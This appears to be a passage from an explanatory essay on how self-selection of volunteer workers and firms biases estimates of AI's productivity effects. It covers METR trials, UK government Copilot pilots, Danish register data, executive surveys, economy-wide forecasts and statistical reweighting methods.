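The post ends with a rough estimate that adds back the missing work. It assumes that half of all tasks and developers are missing, and that the speedup on the missing tasks exceeds the observed one by the gap between the two groups of tasks. Averaging observed and missing tasks then gives a speedup of a little under 10%. A similar calculation that starts from the developer with the 25% speedup gives a little under 30%, and the two results average about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that lean towards a high speedup and does not present 20% as a best guess. Half of the estimate's weight rests on a single developer, which is a good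 reason not to use it as a forecast for programmers in general.

The saving could also be more than 20%, because the calculation assumes that the missing tasks resemble the more favourable tasks in the sample. The participant who avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it was describing a 90% saving, far outside anything in TFD's results. If such tasks are common, METR's data contain almost no information about them.

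### The price of going without AI

In early 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. If that is roughly right, a study that asks people to work without AI has to compensate them for a large loss, and the compensation has to rise as the tools improve.

METR regards this evidence as weak. It did not know respondents' salaries, so it had an AI model estimate them from each person's employer and location. Some people named a sum larger than their estimated pay. Most of the value of employees' extra output goes to their employer, so their answers may be a poor measure of productivity.

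Many people also declined to answer the survey. It gathered 349 usable responses, but only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed replied, compared with a much higher share of METR's staff and their contacts. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so this median is too high for technical workers in general if heavy users were more willing to answer questions about AI. It is also far higher than the gain METR's trials found. The developers missing from the follow-up could account for some of that difference, and people's tendency to overestimate AI's help could account for the rest.

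A newer METR experiment doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. METR randomly gave each participant one of two models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

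METR set the task, so participants couldn't hold back the work that AI does best, and hardly anyone had a reason to refuse because everyone had a capable model. But the 1.8 measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, on one task that suits AI well, so it can't correct the earlier estimates of the gain over working without AI. Researchers could in principle combine comparisons of each model with its predecessor, but they would still need to compare the oldest model with no AI, which requires people willing to work without it.

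### Copilot for staff who had not volunteered

METR's developers refused because they did not want to give up AI. Office pilots more often miss people who never asked for the tool. The Department for Business and Trade's pilot is a partial exception, because about 300 of its 1,000 Copilot licences went to randomly chosen staff, balanced by grade and directorate (its main divisions). Those staff had presumably not volunteered when they had the chance, so comparing them with the volunteers could have shown how misleading a volunteer sample is.

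The department lost much of that opportunity because few of the randomly chosen staff returned usable diaries. Of the 300 usable diaries, about 246 (82%) came from some 700 volunteers and 54 (18%) from some 300 randomly chosen staff, which gives reply rates of roughly 35% and 18%. Volunteers had agreed to take part in the evaluation as a condition of getting a licence, which may explain part of the difference. The randomly chosen staff who kept a diary were probably more interested in Copilot than those who didn't, so even this group is partly self-selected.

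The Department for Business and Trade published no separate results for the two groups, whether for time saved, Copilot use or average satisfaction. It found no significant difference in satisfaction, but its tests could easily have missed a real one. Few diaries came from randomly chosen staff, nearly a fifth of all respondents skipped the satisfaction question, and fewer than 1% said they were dissatisfied, which leaves little variation to compare.

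An invented example shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose volunteers saved 40 minutes a day and randomly chosen staff saved 20. With the pilot's mix of diaries, the average would be about 36 minutes. In a department where a fifth of staff would volunteer, the average across all staff would be 24, so a finance director who relied on the pilot's average when deciding whether to buy licences for everyone would overestimate the benefit by half. If the two groups saved the same amount, the mix wouldn't matter. The department that ran the pilot knows who received a licence at random, so it could check which case is closer to the truth, at least for staff who kept diaries.

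### Users and non-users at the Department for Work and Pensions

Another British ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions, collected data on staff without a Copilot licence. For a trial that ran from October 2024 to March 2025, it gave 3,549 licences, first come, first served, to volunteers and to people their colleagues had nominated (DWP, 2026). It then surveyed all the licence holders and a random sample of 9,300 other staff with a similar mix of grades and business areas. About 48% of the licence holders and 27% of the others replied.

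The two groups were fairly alike except in their previous experience with AI and their initial interest in Copilot. DWP measured the differences with Cramér's V, which is 0 when a characteristic is unrelated to having a licence and 1 when the two are perfectly associated. It was at most 0.16 for grade, directorate, job role, gender, age and health, but 0.34 for previous experience with AI and 0.48 for initial interest in Copilot.

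DWP asked both groups how much time they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. It also asked how satisfied they were with their jobs and with the quality of their work, on scales from 1 to 7. It then compared the groups several times, adjusting for more characteristics each time.

| Characteristics adjusted for | Time saved (minutes) | Job satisfaction (points) | Quality of work (points) |
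|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | +0.70 | +0.48 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, job and health | 11 | +0.67 | +0.47 |
| The same, plus interest in AI | 19 | +0.58 | +0.49 |
| The same, plus experience with AI | 19 | +0.56 | +0.49 |

Adjusting for ordinary characteristics barely changed the estimated time saving, but adjusting for interest in AI nearly doubled it. DWP suggests that people who are keen on AI spend longer on these tasks to begin with, perhaps because they like to experiment or polish their emails. Suppose a keen employee used to spend 60 minutes a day on email and Copilot cut that to 40, while a colleague with no interest in AI has always spent 45. Comparing the two gives a saving of 5 minutes, although Copilot saved the keen employee 20.

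The same adjustment lowered the effect on job satisfaction, which suggests that keen staff were happier at work, or readier to say so, with or without Copilot. If the adjusted figures are right, self-selection in this trial hid almost half of the time saving, inflated the gain in job satisfaction by a quarter, and barely affected the quality ratings. So if volunteers make a tool look better on one measure, researchers can't assume they will do the same on another.

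The adjusted figures may be unreliable for two reasons. DWP asked people about their initial interest in Copilot only after the licence holders had used it for months. Half of the licence holders said they had been extremely interested at the start, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping their licences, so some may have remembered more initial interest than they had. The adjustment also depends heavily on the relatively few keen people without a licence and unenthusiastic people with one.

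The size of the saving is also suspicious. DWP describes it as 19 minutes a day across eight tasks, but 19 minutes is the average saving per task, so somebody who did all eight every day would save 155 minutes. When DWP asked licence holders directly, only 30% said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. The estimates include 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, a task on which diaries at the Department for Business and Trade showed no saving. Some of the adjusted gap between users and non-users probably comes from something other than Copilot, such as differences in how keen and indifferent people fill in surveys.

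DWP warns that unmeasured differences between the groups could make its estimates too high. The trial also left out frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so even perfectly adjusted estimates would apply only to people in central offices.

### A company-wide target

A company that wants all its engineers to use AI doesn't need volunteers, which should reduce self-selection. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 564 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Of these developers, 451 adopted AI tools and 113 never did.

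The target did not remove self-selection, because developers still chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Early adopters were more productive than their colleagues by nearly two standard deviations before they adopted, so comparing adopters with non-adopters would have credited AI with a lead that already existed. He et al. instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption. They used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month to estimate what would have happened without adoption.

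Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output per active developer across the company rose more, to 2.09 times its level in early 2025. The rest of that increase affected everyone at about the same time. Better models, AI review tools and changes unrelated to AI may have contributed to it, but He and colleagues can't tell how much each did.

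The 1.5 figure is an average over very different people. In the nine months after adoption, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Productive people may use AI more, so the tripling doesn't show what would happen if a light user became a heavy one. The results also depend on the method. When He and colleagues treated adoption as a single step, the estimated gain ranged from about 14% to 42%, and one of the lower estimates was not statistically significant.

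He and colleagues say readers should treat their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average. The company was enthusiastic about AI, did not limit spending on the tools, and had many new code repositories. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and chance could explain the smaller figure. A bank whose engineers mostly maintain old systems should expect a smaller gain than the software company achieved.

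This upper bound is a judgement based on a favourable site, not a limit that He and colleagues derived mathematically. Another company could exceed it if it started from a lower base or used better tools than those available in April 2026. Counting merged pull requests also misses some of the drawbacks. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

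This ceiling and METR's lower bound don't give a range for the true gain, because they come from different groups of developers. METR's figure is 18% less time per task, which would let a developer finish about 1.2 times as many tasks in the same hours. It describes open-source developers in late 2025, and its interval includes a slowdown. The ceiling of 1.5 times comes from He and colleagues, who counted pull requests at one company several months later.

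METR's follow-up also fits poorly with the pattern by age of code. Its new recruits worked on more varied projects than the original developers, including smaller and newer ones, where AI should help more. Yet their measured speedup was 4%, compared with 18% for the returning developers. The confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the difference. Refusals may also have reduced the new group more, because its members had no earlier connection with METR and had never received the higher pay.

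The 113 developers who never adopted AI may not all have refused it. The records begin more than a year before the company's usage logs do, so some of them may have left before they had the chance. Only 36 developers were still working without AI after the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, too few to measure precisely whether the newest models helped AI users more than non-users. He et al. note that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Such dismissals also remove people whose output would show what a company's engineers could do without AI.

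## Surveys, registers and economy-wide forecasts

Trials and company records leave out the firms that declined to take part. Researchers can avoid this by listing the workers or firms they want to draw conclusions about, inviting a sample of them and counting how many don't answer. Studies that start this way have found much smaller effects of AI than the trials did. The gap isn't necessarily due to volunteering, because the studies also differ in what they measure and when.

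### Danish workers and their pay records

The most thorough of these studies comes from Denmark, where the national statistics office can send surveys to everyone's digital mailbox. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, chose 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including teaching, accounting, customer support and software development. Within each occupation they picked workplaces at random and invited all the relevant staff, except at the largest workplaces, where they drew a random sample. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people. About 26% responded and 22% completed the questionnaire, which left roughly 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

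Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official registers of monthly earnings, hours and occupations. Respondents didn't have to remember or estimate their own pay, and the researchers could also follow colleagues who hadn't answered and people who had since left.

Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbot use and about 4% if not. But both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much each group's earnings changed after that date, a method called difference-in-differences. Two years later, users' earnings and hours had changed no more than non-users', and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Economists had a similar argument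 in the 1990s, when Alan Krueger found that people who used computers at work earned more, and John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke questioned whether the computers were the reason.

Total hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces, again to within 2%. This result bears on whether AI is reducing young workers' employment. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that generative AI had reduced the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16% relative to other workers. The share of early-career workers in the Danish occupations also fell, by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces encouraging chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that fall. The rest may have nothing to do with AI, or firms may have cut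 hiring because they expected AI to take over the work, whether or not they had adopted it. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can't detect cuts made in expectation of AI.

Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of all Danish workers with a job at both dates, not just those who switched without using a chatbot. Changing occupation often brings a raise anyway, so the 12-point gap is poor evidence of AI's effect on their earnings.

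### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks support three of the four panels, and an Australian university runs the other. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and do not pay them. The researchers see the lack of payment as an advantage, because paid online surveys of such narrow groups can attract large numbers of impostors. Executives join to share their views, see the results or stay on good terms with the central bank. These motives have little to do with how much AI helps their firm, so selection on gains should be weaker than in a trial of an AI tool.

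Of these executives, 69% said their firm used AI, but 89% said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the average productivity gain so far at 0.29%. The executives expected a further 1.4% over the next three years.

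*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives at about the same time and measured productivity in two ways. Asked directly, the executives said that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025. They also estimated how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and number of employees, and subtracting the change in employees from the change in revenue implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap arises because revenue takes time to reflect better work. The executives may also overrate AI when asked about it directly, as the developers in METR's study did.

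Almost exactly the same people answered both questions, so selection can't explain why one figure is three times the other. If changing the question can triple the figure within one survey, a gap between a trial and a survey that measure different things is weak evidence that their participants differ.

### Which firms adopt AI

Surveys disagree widely about how many firms use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey and found a much lower rate of use than surveys of executives had.

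| American firms in 2025 or at the turn of 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 78% | NBER |
| Invested in AI during 2025 | 59% | Baslandze and colleagues |
| Use AI in at least one business function | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same, weighting firms by employment | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |

Some of the spread comes from the mix of firms. Small businesses far outnumber large ones and use AI less, so weighting by employment raises the Census figure. The definition of use probably matters as well, since an executive may answer yes because some of the staff use ChatGPT. Bonney and colleagues counted workers' own use separately and found it at 23% of firms. Even if a trial's gain applied to every firm that uses AI, a national forecast of the total gain would be more than four times as large with 78% of firms using AI as with 18%.

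The surveys agree much more closely on which firms adopt. In the Census data, use reaches 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Yotzov and colleagues found more use at larger, more productive and better-paying firms, and less at older firms and those with older directors. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026) linked records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's business product, to company accounts up to March 2026. American public companies that bought it tended to be larger and more valuable, and to spend more intensively on research and on sales and administration. The big firms in the Copilot trial therefore look more like other adopters than like firms in general.

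A firm can have a typical size and industry and still be unusual in how it uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that among Danish workers in the same occupation, firm characteristics such as age and productivity explained only 1.3% of the differences in whether employers encouraged chatbots. Workers also differ in whether they use AI for the same task. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. For most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do the task use generative AI for it, and the share is never more than 70%.

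In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 42% of executives whose firms had not invested in AI thought the technology too immature, 36% said their staff lacked training and 36% had concerns about privacy. The first two reasons suggest that these firms would gain less from AI than adopters, at least for now, but concerns about privacy don't.

### Where selection returns

Even with a good sampling frame, the people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. The Danes who completed the questionnaire were 46 years old on average, compared with 43 for everyone invited. Younger workers use chatbots more, so the survey may slightly understate use unless researchers adjust for age. To look for less visible differences, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize they offered for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 Danish kroner. The largest prize raised the completion rate from 20%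 to about 23%, and the share of respondents who used chatbots at work differed by at most two percentage points between the prize groups. This is reassuring about people whom a larger prize can persuade, but it is little evidence about the three-quarters or more who did not finish the questionnaire at any prize level.

In the *Internet Appendix* to their study (2026), Baslandze and colleagues report that 602 of about 2,500 panel members (24%) answered the AI questions. Among the roughly 1,330 who had answered any survey in the previous two years, the rate was 45%. The researchers added executives from two business networks and Duke University alumni, then reweighted the answers to match the national mix of firms by sector and size. This lowered the average gain only slightly, from 1.8% to 1.7% by the direct question, and left the implied gain at 0.6%. That rules out an unrepresentative mix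 of sectors and sizes as the problem, but in any sector, executives who find AI exciting might be readier to answer questions about it.

Bick and colleagues drew their respondents from a commercial online panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample of Americans. They weighted the answers to match official employment data. They also cite earlier work in which ChatGPT use among their respondents closely matched use in a survey that sampled home addresses and included people without internet access. This check is more useful than a match on age or sex because an online panel could easily have overstated the use of an online tool.

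Self-reports can also mislead because workers may report gains too small to appear in their employer's accounts. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and the EU, and 79% of those who used AI said it had improved their productivity. A clerk who saves ten minutes a week can honestly answer yes, so this result is compatible with 89% of executives seeing no effect on sales per employee. The public-sector figure also leaves out non-users, including anyone who tried a chatbot, found it useless and stopped.

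Comparing adopters with non-adopters brings back the original problem, which is that firms choose whether to adopt. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter, using data on AI collected with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021 from tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Factories one standard deviation higher on the paper's index of AI use had total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, including labour and equipment) 1.33% lower than similar factories, even though they had chosen to adopt.

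McElheran and colleagues then estimated a complier effect, which covers businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on an outside factor related to the AI skills available at the plant. Adoption lowered these businesses' productivity by an estimated 44%. The researchers do not think this applies to digitally advanced businesses that would have adopted anyway, and the figure is hard to take literally because it is so large. Its direction fits selection on gains, though. Businesses that are undecided about AI seem to lose much more at first than keen ones do, so a trial of keen businesses would make the early effects look better than they would be for the others.

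The early adopters later grew faster than other manufacturers. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. But these figures cover only businesses that survived. If some adopters closed after a bad start, a factory owner deciding today whether to adopt AI faces a worse average outcome than the figures suggest.

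### Do volunteers explain the gap?

An earlier version of the Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), found that chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours. Trials in the same occupations have often found gains above 15%.

Much of that gap disappears once both figures measure the same thing. The typical Danish user opened a chatbot only every third or fourth working day, and saved 6% to 7% of their time on those days. Savings were highest in the jobs that the trials had covered, such as marketing, customer support and software development, and about half as large among teachers, accountants and financial advisers. A trial that times a writing task measures the saving on that task alone. If workers spend a fifth of the week on such tasks and AI cuts the time they take by 37%, they save about 7% of the week.

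The Copilot trial is a useful test because it measured time over whole weeks. Workers who were offered Copilot saved 1.3 hours a week on email, or about 3% of a 40-hour week, which is close to the Danish figure even though the trial's firms were volunteers. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since the Danish one covers all tasks and relies on workers' estimates, while the trial's covers only email and includes people who never used the tool. But the difference is small enough to explain without assuming that the volunteer firms were unusual.

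The Danish data also allow a rough estimate of how much employer encouragement matters. Chatbot use was 83% among workers whose employers encouraged it and 47% among other workers, and users' time savings and other benefits were 10% to 40% greater with encouragement. Multiplying the differences in use and benefits gives about 2 to 2.5 times as much benefit per worker at an encouraging firm. If the partner firms in trials resemble encouraging firms, this could be a real part of the gap, though well short of fivefold. Partner firms may be more unusual than that, because 43% of the Danish workers had encouraging employers and very few firms take part in trials.

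Even the 2 to 2.5 is an uncertain estimate of the effect of encouragement, since firms may encourage chatbots because their work suits them. But encouragement also draws in people who expect to benefit less, which lowers the average benefit among users. The surveyed users are volunteers too. If people take up chatbots when they expect to gain, the average worker would save less than 2.8%, and the gap between trials and the whole workforce is wider than it looks.

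Several other explanations would produce large gains in trials and small ones in the population even if every trial firm were perfectly typical.

**Saving time does not necessarily increase output.** More than 80% of Danish users spent the time they saved on other tasks, some of which exist only because of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's work or making sure its use complied with rules, and another 26% involved building it into existing routines. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot now had to look for AI-written homework. If people keep working their usual hours and use the saved time for something else, recorded hours won't show the saving.

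Gains from a new technology take years to appear because firms first have to train people and rearrange work, and output can fall while they do. Economists call this a productivity J-curve. The American factories followed it, and executives in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues expected the implied gain to rise from 0.6% in 2025 to 1.8% in 2026. A trial of a few months can also miss these gains, so slow adjustment alone isn't enough to tell whether a trial's figure is too high or too low for the long run.

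**Productivity can rise without a matching rise in pay.** In the 2025 version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains had reached their pay. At the upper rate, a 15% productivity gain would raise earnings by about 1%. The Danish register data cannot reliably detect an effect that small, because they rule out only effects above 2%. Productivity gains as large as those in the trials could therefore have occurred even though the study found no effect on earnings. The 3% to 7% estimate relies on workers' own reports of time saved. If the true gains were larger, an even smaller share reached their pay.

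**Firms can grow at competitors' expense.** Suppose two rival shops each sell 100 items a week and only one starts using AI. If ten sales then move to it from the other shop, comparing the two suggests that AI added 20 sales, even though total sales haven't changed. Trials that measure revenue and surveys that compare adopters with non-adopters can both have this problem. Trials that time people on a task avoid it.

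**The data predate today's tools.** The Danish registers run to December 2024, the performance data on American factories end in 2022, and the executive surveys finished in January 2026. None of them covers a full year of work with the coding agents that Microsoft's engineers took up that winter. The trials with the largest gains also used early tools, so the age of the data may mean that all of these figures are out of date, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap between them.

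The gains are even smaller when averaged over the whole workforce. The 11 Danish occupations account for about 20% of the country's working hours. If about three in five of these workers use chatbots and save 2.8% of their time, the saving is about 0.3% of all hours worked in Denmark. That is close to the 0.29% average gain in the four-country survey. The match could be a coincidence, since the countries and dates differ and people in other occupations use chatbots too.

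So the inference fails as it stands. Unusual firms and keen workers probably account for some of the gap, and in the factory data, reluctant adopters appear to do worse. But differences in how often people use AI, which tasks they use it for and what researchers count as a gain can explain most of the rest, even if the firms and workers in trials are typical.

### Trial results inside forecasts

Most economy-wide forecasts have to get the size of AI's effect from somewhere, and they often get it from trials. The best known is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise total factor productivity in the United States by at most 0.66% over ten years. His method follows from a result called Hulten's theorem. A cost saving on some tasks raises the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to those tasks' share of all costs, so

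gain = share of tasks affected × saving in labour costs on those tasks × labour's share of their costs

Acemoglu took the saving from experiments, mainly Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's test of ChatGPT on writing tasks and the study of customer support agents at a software company. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, those studies found a time saving of 37% and a productivity gain of 15%, which average 26%. Dividing Acemoglu's 0.66% forecast by 26% gives about 2.5%, which must equal the share of tasks AI affects multiplied by labour's share of costs. If labour makes up about 55% of costs, AI would affect fewer than 5% of all tasks.

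The saving enters the formula as a simple multiplier, so any selection bias in the experiments passes straight through to the forecast.

| Saving in labour costs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| 17% (a third lower) | 0.44% |
| 26% | 0.66% |
| 35% (a third higher) | 0.88% |

Corrections of this size are plausible under List's illustrative assumptions. The correction cuts the result by about a third if one in ten invited firms joins a study and the firms that gain most are modestly more likely to join. It raises the result by about a third if half of the invited firms join and those that gain most are modestly less likely to.

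The choice of study matters more than that. Experiments in the occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed found gains ranging from 15% for the support agents to 58% for programmers, the latter in a study by Sida Peng and colleagues. Using these figures in the formula instead of 26% gives forecasts of 0.38% and 1.47%. The 15% comes from one company, and the 58% from the kind of laboratory exercise in which AI tends to look best.

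Selection also affects the share of tasks, though less obviously. Firms usually begin with the tasks that AI does best, so the saving in early studies may not hold as AI spreads. Suppose AI eventually affects twice as many tasks as Acemoglu assumed, but the added tasks save only half as much. The forecast would rise from 0.66% to 0.99%, rather than to the 1.32% expected if the added tasks saved as much as the original ones. Better models have the opposite effect, because they increase both the number of tasks that AI can do and the saving on each.

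Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity growth differ by far more than a third. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a framework similar to Acemoglu's and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, a range whose top is about 18 times its bottom. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani put the gain in labour productivity at 1.5 points a year for ten years, or about 16% in total. Fixing selection bias in the trials would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about the national effect, but it would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to buy a tool for particular tasks it already knows.

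The formula also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. Baslandze and colleagues found that AI's productivity gains were largest at firms that had invested to develop new products or reach customers better, and that cost-cutting was a weaker predictor. A forecast built from trials that time people on familiar tasks leaves these gains out. But some of the extra revenue may come from competitors, so adding up the gains that firms report would overstate the total.

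Surveys of what executives expect don't rely on trials. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predict a productivity gain of 1.4% over three years, or nearly 0.5% a year. That is about seven times Acemoglu's rate, although the executives were thinking of sales per employee and his figure is for total factor productivity. Executives in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales a year ahead, but they have had decades of practice at that and only a few years with generative AI. According to NBER, American employees who answered the same questions as the executives expected a productivity gain of 0.9%, compared with 2.3% among American executives. The employees also expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, while the executives expected a fall of 1.2%.

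## Reweighting results to a wider population

A forecaster who puts a trial's result straight into a formula treats the people in the trial as if they represented the whole workforce. Researchers who know how the two groups differ can improve on this by reweighting the results, which means counting some of the studied people or firms more heavily until the mix matches the target population. Pollsters do this when too few young people answer their calls.

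### The two assumptions

Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer explain when reweighting works in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences* (2005). They imagine a government that has used a lottery to test a job-training programme in one place and wants to predict its effect elsewhere.

Reweighting results from a training program to another location assumes that, among people with the same measured traits, location is unrelated to how they would fare with or without the training. In AI trials, the same assumption means that firms that joined would gain as much on average as firms with the same measured traits that stayed out.

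Reweighting methods also assume overlap, meaning that every kind of person or firm in the target population had some chance of being studied. If a trial accepted only companies with more than 1,000 staff, it has no small firms to weight more heavily.

Allcott points out that the no-hidden-differences assumption can be weaker, because only the gain from AI has to be unrelated to taking part. For example, staff at a partner consultancy can be unusually fast writers, as long as the tool saves them as much time as it would save anyone else.

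When both assumptions hold, researchers can calculate the effect in the target population. In List's notation, with X for the measured traits,

E(β | target) = Σ E(β | P = 1, X = x) × Pr(X = x | target)

where the sum runs over every combination of traits x. Overlap guarantees that each combination has some studied firms, and the lottery gives their average gain. If there are no hidden differences, unstudied firms with the same traits have the same average gain. The last step is to average these gains using each combination's share of the target population.

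In the 100-firm example, suppose researchers can tell which type each firm is. The trial measures a 20% gain at high-gain firms and 5% at the others. High-gain firms are 20% of the target population, so the reweighted estimate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%, which is correct. The volunteers' average of 13.3% was too high only because 10 of the 18 volunteers were high-gain firms.

### Three ways to calculate the estimate

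Reweighting takes one line of arithmetic if researchers adjust for a single trait that divides firms into two kinds. Adjusting for a dozen traits requires a statistical model, because most combinations of traits contain one studied firm or none, and the model has to estimate results for those combinations.

Researchers can use the traits of studied and unstudied firms to estimate each firm's chance of joining, usually with logistic regression. They then weight each studied firm by one divided by that chance. Half of the high-gain firms joined, so each high-gain volunteer has a weight of 2 and represents two firms. A tenth of the low-gain firms joined, so each low-gain volunteer has a weight of 10. The ten high-gain volunteers have a total weight of 20 and the eight low-gain volunteers have 80, which again gives 8%.

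*Weight a Minute* (2025) multiplies every weight by the overall participation rate, which is 0.18 here. The weights become 0.36 and 1.8, but the answer stays the same because the calculation divides by the total weight.

A vendor might care only about the firms that stayed out. Each participating firm is then weighted by its odds of staying out, (1 − p) / p, where p is its chance of joining. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) describes this weighting for clinical trials. In the example, the weights are 1 and 9, and the estimate is 6.8%, which equals the true average gain of the 82 firms that declined.

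The second option is to model the gain. Researchers use the trial to estimate how the gain varies with firms' traits, predict it for every firm in the target population and average the predictions. In the example, the model predicts a gain of 20% for high-gain firms and 5% for the others, which averages to 8% over all 100 firms. This method can hide a lack of overlap. A line fitted to firms with 1,000 to 50,000 staff also yields a prediction for a firm with five, and nothing in the output shows that the trial included no firm that small.

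The third option combines the two. Researchers average the predictions over the target population, then add the weighted average of the prediction errors at the studied firms. Statisticians call this *doubly robust* because the estimate is right if either the prediction model or the weighting model is right.

If the researchers wrongly predict a 13.3% gain for every firm, the prediction is 6.7 points too low for high-gain firms and 8.3 points too high for the others. With the correct participation weights, the average error is 0.2 × 6.7 − 0.8 × 8.3, or about −5.3 points, and adding it to 13.3% corrects the estimate to 8%. If the weights are wrong but the predictions are right, there are no errors to average and the estimate is still 8%. If the researchers predict 13.3% for every firm and also weight all volunteers equally, the errors average to zero and the estimate stays at 13.3%.

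Researchers can choose weights that make the studied group's averages match known averages for the population, instead of modelling the chance of joining. Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Is it who you are or where you are?* It suits studies of firms because statistical offices publish averages but seldom release records of individual companies. It also avoids a weakness of participation models, which can leave a small sample unlike the target population after weighting, even when the model is correct.

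Many different sets of weights can produce the same averages. A popular method called *entropy balancing* picks the set closest to equal weights. But matching averages does not guarantee that combinations of traits match. A weighted sample can have the right shares of large firms and of software firms and still have far too many large software firms.

### The cost of large weights

Reweighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted firms can dominate it. Researchers measure the loss with the *effective sample size*, using a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

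effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the 100-firm example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 840, so the 18 volunteers provide about as much information as 12 equally weighted firms. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) uses the effective sample size to check the weights on 229,966 records of people in retraining programmes.

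The loss is much worse when a common kind of firm rarely volunteers. If only one of the 80 low-gain firms had joined, it would have a weight of 80, and the effective sample size of the 11 volunteers would be about 1.6. The estimate would be 8% only if that firm were typical of the 80.

Researchers often cap extreme weights for this reason, but capping brings back some of the bias. Limiting the lone firm's weight to 20 raises the effective sample size to 3.6 and the estimate to 12.5%. That is better than the 11 volunteers' plain average of 18.6%, but still much too high.

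### When the important trait is missing

So far the researchers could see each firm's type. Now suppose that the 80 low-gain firms look identical in the data, but half of them gain 10% and the other half gain nothing. Of these 80, only firms that gain 10% volunteer.

| Type of firm | Firms | Gain | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-gain | 20 | 20% | 10 |
| Recorded as low-gain, actual gain 10% | 40 | 10% | 8 |
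| Recorded as low-gain, no actual gain | 40 | 0% | 0 |

The volunteers' average gain is 15.6%. Reweighting by recorded type lowers the estimate to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%, but the true average across the 100 firms is 8%, so reweighting removes slightly less than half of the bias.

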